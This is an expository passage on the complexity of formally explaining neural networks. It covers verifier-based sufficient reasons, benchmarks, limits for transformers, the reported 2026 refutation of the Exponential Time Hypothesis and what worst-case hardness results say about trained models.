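Boumazouza and colleagues also tested ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 image classifier with roughly 110,000 weights and two residual blocks, in which some values skip over layers. Exact methods consistently ran out of time or memory. With a radius of two brightness levels, a single round of FAME freed only about 5 of the 1,024 pixels. Repeated rounds freed 476 on average and took 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor. The paper also reports an average of 241 freed pixels for the full procedure, without explaining why it is lower. By either average, the reasons contain more than half of the image. They are provably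 sufficient, but the bounds are too loose to determine how many of their pixels are unnecessary.

Kolárik and colleagues avoid some of the splitting by holding selected neurons in the state they have on the actual input. Their explanations are formulas instead of lists of features, so they can express relationships such as "income is greater than debt" and cover inputs that a list of fixed values would exclude. They report that the method works for deep networks that earlier logic-based methods could not handle. The formulas are still large and complex, so people need visualisations or other tools to interpret them.

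### Networks built from small parts

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) describes computing a minimum reason for ordinary networks as infeasible even for toy examples, but shows that it is practical for additive models in which each component is a small neural network with a single input.

The method ranks features by how much each could lower the total score, as for other additive models. It finds each component's lowest output by binary search. For example, if the output lies between −4 and 4, the verifier first checks whether it is always at least 0. If not, the next call checks −2. The search continues until the ranges for different features no longer overlap. A second binary search then finds how many of the top-ranked features the reason must contain, which takes about five calls on the whole model for 30 features.

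Bassan and colleagues' logarithmic figure for the number of calls assumes one processor per feature. The number also depends on how close the features' effects are to each other, and in the worst case it is proportional to the length of the model's description. The following table compares the method with ordinary deletion on three datasets.

| Dataset | Minimum reason | Deletion, ordered by sensitivity | Deletion, in listed order |
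|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.3 features, 637 s | 16.6 features, 635 s |
| Credit | 3.8 features, 133 s | 3.8 features, 408 s | 12.4 features, 474 s |
| FICO HELOC (home loans) | 5.6 features, 318 s | 9.5 features, 250 s | 15.6 features, 146 s |

The method was slower than deletion on the home-loan data, but its reasons were much shorter. Unlike the reasons for images, these are short enough for a person to read. When Bassan and colleagues replaced the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced samples per component, the computation took 5 to 7 seconds on the credit and home-loan data, but only 31% of the credit reasons and 25% of the home-loan reasons were sufficient.

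*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* extends the approach to components with several inputs, using its stricter standard for sufficiency. A verifier computes lower and upper bounds on the loss that each group of free features could cause. An integer-programming solver then finds the shortest reason twice, once with each set of bounds. If the two reasons have the same number of features, that number is the true minimum. Across nine benchmarks, the paper's methods found much shorter reasons than standard algorithms and were often faster.

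### Training a network to explain itself

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, train a network to output a sufficient reason along with its prediction. For each feature, the network also outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the features with at least 0.5 form the proposed reason. During training, the network runs a second time on an input that keeps those features and changes the others. Training minimises

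L = L_pred + λL_faith + ξL_card.

L_pred penalises wrong predictions, L_faith penalises a different prediction on the second run, and L_card is the sum of the numbers for all the features, which favours short reasons. The constants λ and ξ set the balance between the three. If ξ is almost zero, training does little to change the network's initial, random selection, and the reason stays at about half of the input.

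The other features can be replaced with fixed values, random values or values chosen by an adversarial attack, which changes the features step by step in the direction most likely to alter the prediction. The image results below used attacks.

| Images | Network | Share of input in reason | Reasons that survived the attack | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Feed-forward | 1.4% | 99.3% | +0.15% |
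| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.5% | 80.9% | −4.7% |

Producing a reason took a small fraction of a second because the network outputs it with the prediction. The method also worked with BERT, a language model from 2018. On film reviews, the reasons contained 29% of the text on average, and 98% of them preserved the prediction when a neutral placeholder replaced every word outside the reason.

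None of this proves that a reason is sufficient. Training makes failures less common on the examples it uses, but doesn't rule them out on other inputs. An attack can prove that a reason fails by finding a counterexample, as it did for 19% of the ImageNet reasons, but it may also miss one. If the network is small enough, an engineer can check the proposed reason with one verifier call instead of the hundreds that deletion needs. The method also changes the network during training, so it can't explain a network that is already in use.

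### Fast explanations without proofs

The most widely used explanation methods don't prove anything about the network. LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs on inputs similar to the one being explained. Integrated gradients adds up the output's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a reference input to the actual one. These methods only need to run the network or compute its gradients, so engineers can use them on networks far too large for a verifier.

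Anchors and a similar method called SIS use samples to look for sufficient reasons. Bassan and colleagues used a verifier to test the results on the same three networks as before.

| Method | Digits: sufficient, time | CIFAR-10: sufficient, time | Traffic signs: sufficient, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 25%, 0.6 s | 3%, 1.2 s | 17%, 0.1 s |
| SIS | 22%, 323 s | 0%, 554 s | 6%, 95 s |
| Verifier with merging | 100%, 122 s | 100%, 1,181 s | 100%, 10,235 s |

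Anchors isn't designed to pass a test this strict, because it allows a few exceptions. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan and colleagues also tested Anchors on handwritten digits, but with attacks instead of a verifier. The attacks found no counterexample to 97.5% of its reasons, even though each free pixel could change by up to 0.12 instead of 0.01. The two studies used different networks, and the verifier may have failed to confirm some valid reasons. Still, the large difference is a reason not to treat a failed attack as evidence that no counterexample exists.

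### The distance to language models

By number of weights, the largest network with provably sufficient reasons is probably the CIFAR-10 network in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, which has about 4.2 million, but its proofs cover only tiny changes to the image. ResNet-2B has far fewer weights, but its structure is more complex and its proofs cover changes nearly eight times as large. Boumazouza and colleagues believe their explanations for ResNet-2B are the first formal ones for such a complex architecture.

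Bassan, Elboher and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models. GPT-2 Small, released in 2019, has about 124 million weights, thirty times as many as that CIFAR-10 network. Current language models can have hundreds of billions or more.

Size is one obstacle with transformers, and attention is another. Attention multiplies values that all depend on the input, so fixing the state of every ReLU does not make the network linear. A small radius also has no clear meaning for text, because one word can't change into another by a small amount. If ten words can each be any of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts.

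Bassan and colleagues explained a small classifier of medical sentences in less than a second. But they varied the entries of an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the whole sentence, so the explanation identifies entries in that list instead of words. The classifier also had few nonlinear units.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) proves claims about circuits, which are narrower than end-to-end verification of arbitrary language models. For example, it proves that a circuit makes the same decisions as a short program on every input in a specified domain. It also modifies transformers to make such claims easier to prove, in one case by replacing a circuit's attention mechanism with the program itself.

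## How much do worst-case results say about trained networks?

Checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete, yet verifiers can do it in a fraction of a second for some small trained networks. Both are possible because coNP-completeness describes the worst case. The result's implications for a trained network depend on whether the assumptions behind the result are true and on how much the network resembles the ones in the proof.

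### What remains unproved

The reductions can turn any formula into a network whether or not P equals NP, so explaining a network is at least as hard as satisfiability. The assumption that P does not equal NP is needed only to conclude that both problems are hard.

Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson puts his confidence in it at 96%. His confidence fell from 97% to 95% when AI models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, and rose by a point in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The result shows that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute the permanent, a particular sum of products of a matrix's entries. Computers can also work on individual bits, so the result does not settle whether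 P equals NP.

### The refuted hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis stated that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps. (3-SAT is satisfiability for formulas with n variables and at most three literals per clause.) Models from OpenAI and Anthropic found algorithms that refute it. For any fixed clause length, they decide whether a formula is satisfiable, and even count its solutions, in time

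2^O(n log log n / √log n),

times a polynomial in the size of the formula. The O hides a constant factor. Whatever that constant is, √log n eventually outgrows log log n by more than the constant, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every c. OpenAI also released a proof of a slightly weaker bound in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and Computational Complexity reports that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali then wrote simpler proofs.

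Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one version of the algorithm with an example that can be checked by hand. Five of the eight possible assignments satisfy the formula

(x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃).

One can count the assignments that satisfy both clauses by giving each clause a score of 1 if an assignment satisfies it and 0 if not, multiplying the two scores, and adding up the products over all assignments. Because the clauses share x₂, one can't count the solutions of each separately and multiply the results. The algorithm therefore replaces x₂ in the second clause with the mixture (1 − T)x₂ + Tx₃, where T is an adjustable number.

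1. At T = 0 the formula is unchanged, so the total is the count we want.
2. At T = 1 the second clause reads "x₃ or x₃". It no longer shares a variable with the first, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3.
3. As T varies, the total follows a straight line with slope −2. Going back from T = 1 to T = 0 therefore adds 2, which gives the correct count of 5.

For larger formulas the total is a polynomial in T, and the algorithm reconstructs it from its values and slopes at a few well-chosen points. At these points the formula splits into nearly independent groups of variables. The groups still share a few summary numbers, such as how many variables in a group are true, and the algorithm must try every combination of these numbers. Smaller groups require more summary numbers, and fewer points require more slopes, which take a lot of computation. The running time comes from balancing these demands. OpenAI's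 best bound uses a different method, which combines small tables of numbers along a network.

The new running time is still very far from polynomial, because its exponent grows faster than n to any power below 1, such as n^0.99. It therefore doesn't affect the results that place explanation problems in NP, coNP, Σ₂ᵖ or #P, or the conclusion that these problems have no polynomial-time algorithms if P ≠ NP.

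### Which lower bounds survive?

The results that lost their support are those that used the hypothesis to establish how much time a problem takes. One example from Computational Complexity's post is that finding a clique of k vertices takes time n^(ck) for some constant c, apart from a factor that depends only on k. The reduction from Clique to circuits extends this bound to explanation. A clique of k vertices corresponds to a circuit with about k²/2 neurons, so under the hypothesis, the exponent for finding a circuit of K neurons had to grow at least in proportion to √K. Without the hypothesis, W[1]-hardness still implies that no fixed exponent is enough for all K, but the exponent might grow much more slowly.

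Brunner and colleagues recover most of the lost bounds, in a slightly weaker form, from an older assumption. Stearns and Hunt proposed this assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, in 1990. It holds that no algorithm decides satisfiability in time 2^(L^(1−ε)), where L is the length of the formula and ε is any positive constant. The new algorithms are too slow to contradict it. Brunner and colleagues show that, if the hypothesis is true, no algorithm finds a smallest vertex cover in time 2^(n^0.99) on graphs with n vertices. The network built from such a graph has one input per vertex, so the same bound applies to finding the smallest change that alters a network's output. The loss is small, since n^0.99 is about 933 when n is 1,000.

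FPT ≠ W[1] has also not been refuted. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies it, but it could still be true if the hypothesis is false. Molter examines whether the new algorithms could refute it another way, by writing Clique as a formula. Suppose the Clique problem is to find 20 mutual friends among 10,000 people. Fourteen bits are enough to number each person, so a list of 20 takes only 280 variables. But the formula also needs clauses to prevent any two people who are not friends from filling any two places on the list, and each of these clauses has 28 literals. The new algorithms need clauses of a fixed length. Splitting a clause of 28 literals into clauses of three takes 25 extra variables, so if half of all pairs are not friends, the whole formula needs more than 200 billion variables.

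Long clauses cause no such difficulty for a ReLU network, because one hidden unit can represent a clause of any length. This leads to a lower bound that matters more for explanation than how hard 3-SAT turns out to be. A network can read a list of k people chosen from N, using about k log₂ N binary inputs, and output 1 exactly when the list is a clique. Suppose an algorithm could decide whether a given network outputs 1 on some input in time 2^(n/g(n)), times a polynomial in the network's size, where n is the number of inputs and g grows without limit. When g(n) is at least k, the first factor is at most about N, so the total time is polynomial. When g(n) is below k, n is bounded by a function of k alone, and so is the first factor. Clique would then be fixed-parameter tractable.

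Therefore, if FPT ≠ W[1], no such algorithm exists, at least if one can compute how large n must be for g(n) to reach a given value. Molter lists this bound for formulas with clauses of any length, and it carries over to networks because the translation adds no inputs. So there is still good reason to believe that, in the worst case, checking sufficient reasons takes time exponential in the number of free features.

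The main assumptions now stand as follows.

| Assumption | A conclusion that depends on it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | No polynomial-time algorithm can check every sufficient reason or compute every Shapley value exactly | Open |
| Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems need more than a polynomial number of calls to an NP oracle | A verifier cannot always find a shortest sufficient reason in a polynomial number of calls | Open |
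| FPT ≠ W[1] | Looking only for very small circuits does not make the search easy | Open |
| Satisfiability Hypothesis | Finding the smallest change takes more than 2^(n^0.99) steps on some networks | Open |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | The obvious method for verifying networks with few real-valued inputs is essentially optimal | Refuted in October 2026 |

The second, third and fourth assumptions each imply P ≠ NP, so they are riskier than P ≠ NP alone. A few hardness results need no unproven assumption. One is that no algorithm can decide whether a transformer with exact arithmetic accepts any text.

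### Why explanations do not get faster

To use the new algorithms on a network, an engineer would first have to turn the network into a formula with short clauses. The standard method, which Brunner and colleagues describe, introduces a new variable for the output of every logic gate. For an OR gate with inputs x and y and output z, three clauses force z to equal "x or y". The inputs determine the values of all the new variables, so the formula has exactly one solution for each input on which the network outputs 1. The same translation therefore works for counting problems such as computing Shapley values.

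But the formula has far more variables than the network has inputs. In a network with 784 yes/no pixels, 100 hidden units and eight-bit weights, adding up the weights for one hidden unit takes about 7,000 one-bit adders of five gates each, so the formula for all 100 units has about 3.5 million variables. For formulas with few clauses per variable, such as this one, the new algorithms have a better bound of 2^O(n/√log n). If the hidden constant were 1, the exponent would be about 900,000, compared with 784 for trying every image. The algorithms would beat trying every image only if the formula had fewer than about 2,200 variables, or three per pixel, and this network has 100 weights per pixel.

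Even a much smaller overhead can cancel the gain. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives the example of problems whose solution must be a connected part of a graph. A natural formula for this needs on the order of n log n variables for n vertices, and with that many, the new bounds no longer give a subexponential algorithm. Subset Sum, the problem of finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total, does not benefit either, according to Computational Complexity. Its best algorithms still take about 2^(n/2) steps for a list of n numbers. Subset Sum is the problem that makes two linear models that vote together hard to explain.

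The saving also grows very slowly. If we ignore the constant, the general bound multiplies n by log log n/√log n. With logarithms to base 2, this factor is 1 at n = 2¹⁶, which means no saving, and 0.75 at n = 2⁶⁴. With natural logarithms, which OpenAI's proof uses, the factors are 0.72 and 0.57 respectively.

The constant matters even more. Dias and Lima calculated how many variables a formula needs before the new bounds beat trying all 2ⁿ assignments.

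| Hidden constant | Any formula | Formula with few clauses per variable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10³² | 55 |
| 3 | 10¹²⁶ | 8,100 |
| 10 | 10³⁵¹⁷ | 10⁴³ |

OpenAI's paper does not state its constants, so Dias and Lima extracted one from the proof. The constant is about 600,000 for random 3-SAT formulas at the density where they are typically hardest. For any formula with few clauses per variable, the running time guaranteed by the proof is longer than trying every assignment would take, unless the number of variables and clauses, written in binary, has more than a billion digits. No network small enough to store would produce a formula that large. The algorithm might run faster than the proof guarantees, but Dias and Lima find that the main estimate behind the constant is close to the number of cases the algorithm has to go through.

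The refutation could still lead to better methods. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT who had long doubted the hypothesis, calls the refutation "still a theoretical result" in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), but thinks it could make computing much more efficient in many areas. Russell Impagliazzo, one of the two people who proposed the hypothesis, expects it to affect almost no one outside the field immediately.

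### Solvers that usually succeed

The networks in hardness proofs encode puzzles, and ordinary trained networks may be much easier to explain. Experience with other NP-hard problems gives some reason for optimism. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) describes a search for the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a route 855,597 units long. By June, researchers had proved that no route was shorter than 855,528 units. In May 2004, after the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on one machine, they proved that Helsgaun's route was the shortest. Checking every route would have been infeasible. However, their work solved only this instance and did not provide a fast method for others.

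Satisfiability solvers succeed much more routinely. *An Exponential Separation Between Deterministic CDCL and DPLL Solvers* (Samar, Vinyals and Ganesh, 2026) notes that they regularly handle practical formulas with millions of variables. Practical solvers are fast because they exploit the structure of the formula. The new subexponential algorithms did not contribute to this success. Dias and Lima show that the version with the adjustable number T takes more than polynomial time on a simple chain of two-literal clauses, even though an ordinary program can count the chain's solutions in linear time.

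Most modern SAT solvers guess the value of a variable, work out the consequences, and repeat until they reach a contradiction. They then add a clause that rules out the combination of guesses responsible. Verifiers that record impossible combinations of ReLU states use the same idea. If such a solver always made the best possible guesses, it could find a short proof that a formula is unsatisfiable whenever one exists in resolution, a standard proof system. Older solvers, which backtrack without adding clauses, sometimes need exponentially longer proofs.

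But a short proof is no help if the solver cannot find it, and no polynomial-time algorithm can always find short resolution proofs unless P = NP. Samar and colleagues therefore study a solver that uses a fixed rule for its guesses. They consider a family of unsatisfiable formulas that encode the false statement that a finite list of items can be ordered with no smallest item. They prove that the solver refutes these formulas in polynomial time, whereas every solver of the older kind needs exponential time.

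Their proof also shows how sensitive this success can be to a solver's settings. The rule gives each variable a score that rises when the variable is part of a newly learned clause, and multiplies all scores by a constant after each contradiction. The proof requires that constant to be at most 0.5. In earlier experiments with a real solver, a constant of 0.6 also gave polynomial running times on these formulas, but 0.95 did not. Someone who had tried only 0.95 might have concluded that the formulas were hard.

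It is reasonable to expect verifiers to handle many networks well, but past successes are a poor basis for predicting which ones. Among trained networks, exact methods worked for a digit classifier but failed on ResNet-2B, even though ResNet-2B has fewer weights.

Average-case theorems do not establish how hard it is to explain trained networks either. Blanc and colleagues average over random inputs, and Soltanalian averages over random noise in the weights, but neither averages over the networks that training tends to produce.

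### Is "good enough" easier?

A hardness theorem can matter even to people who don't need a perfect answer, because finding an approximate one can also be hard. *Most Probable Explanations In Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2011) makes this argument in a related field. A Bayesian network is a diagram of which uncertain events depend directly on which others, with probabilities attached. An explanation is the most probable combination of the unobserved events, given the observed ones. For example, a doctor might observe severe headaches, memory problems and a clear brain scan, while whether the patient has cancer is unobserved. Finding the explanation is NP-hard in general, and so is finding a good enough one, for any reasonable definition of "good enough". Cognitive scientists sometimes respond to the first result by saying that the mind only approximates the explanation, and Kwisthout calls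 this response fundamentally flawed because of the second.

The reason is simple for one such definition. We can build a Bayesian network in which an event happens exactly when a given formula is true. If we observe this event, only satisfying assignments have a probability above zero. Even an algorithm that only had to find an explanation with positive probability, however small, would therefore have to find a satisfying assignment.

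Kwisthout concludes that the difficulty comes from the network's structure, not from requiring the best answer. The problem can become easy if each event depends on others only within small, loosely connected groups, or if one explanation is much more probable than the rest.

This applies only partly to neural networks. Structure matters a great deal for them too, and even loose approximations of a shortest sufficient reason are hard to find. But some weaker requirements make the problem much easier, such as asking for a subset-minimal reason instead of a minimum one, or estimating a Shapley value to within a fixed amount instead of a percentage of its true value.

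### Finding the source of the difficulty

It helps to know which part of an instance a hardness proof relies on. Barceló and colleagues work this out for counting. Counting the inputs with output 1 is #P-complete for both perceptrons and ReLU networks, but the proof for perceptrons needs weights with many digits. If the weights are small integers, an algorithm can count these inputs in polynomial time by listing the possible weighted sums, as for two linear models that vote together, and recording how many inputs lead to each. By the theorem of Van den Broeck and colleagues, exact Shapley values for independent features then also take polynomial time.

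A polynomial-time algorithm can estimate a perceptron's count to within any chosen percentage, even when the weights are long. For networks, neither short weights nor approximation helps, because even an estimate to within 50% would be enough to determine whether the network ever outputs 1. The label "#P-complete" applies to both models, so it doesn't show this difference, which is large in practice.

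The number of ReLUs that can change state within the input region is a better guide to the difficulty of verification than the size of the network. With 20 such ReLUs, an exact verifier has at most about a million cases to consider, even if the network has a million other ReLUs whose states are fixed. With 200, there can be about 10⁶⁰ cases. Engineers can measure this number before they start, but a large number does not prove that a problem is hard, because a verifier can often rule out many cases at once.

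Barceló and colleagues recommend this kind of analysis. They list their framework's worst-case focus as a limitation, and want researchers to identify parameters that describe more precisely how difficult a class of models is to interpret in practice.

### Which question to ask

Another limitation Barceló and colleagues list is that the framework's ranking of models depends on which questions one picks, as the conflicting rankings of perceptrons and decision trees show. They leave a more robust definition, one that does not depend on particular questions, to future research.

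Such a definition may not exist. People want explanations for different purposes, and a model can serve one purpose well and another badly. None of these rankings measures whether a person understands the result. For example, a short list of rules may be easy to read even though rule sets rank below decision trees.

Complexity results are more useful for choosing between questions about the same model. A lender that wants to help refused applicants can tell them a specific change that would lead to approval. Confirming that the change would work is much easier than confirming that certain facts always lead to refusal.

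When a program can't find the exact answer, it can sometimes still prove how close its best answer is, as in the search for the Swedish route. For 14 months, Helsgaun's route was not known to be the shortest, but by June 2003 the researchers knew that no other route was more than 69 units shorter. A program that explains networks can report a similar gap. When it searches for a minimum sufficient reason, the contrastive reasons found so far give a lower bound on that reason's size. If the bound is 10 features when time runs out, and the best sufficient reason found has 12, the program has proved that this reason is at most two features larger than the minimum.

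A question can be important even if it is hard to answer. An applicant refused a loan might suspect that people with the same income and debt sometimes get one, and want to know whether those two facts are a sufficient reason for refusal. The lender could respond to every complaint with estimated Shapley values, which take little compute for a form with thirty entries, but even exact values would not answer the applicant's question.
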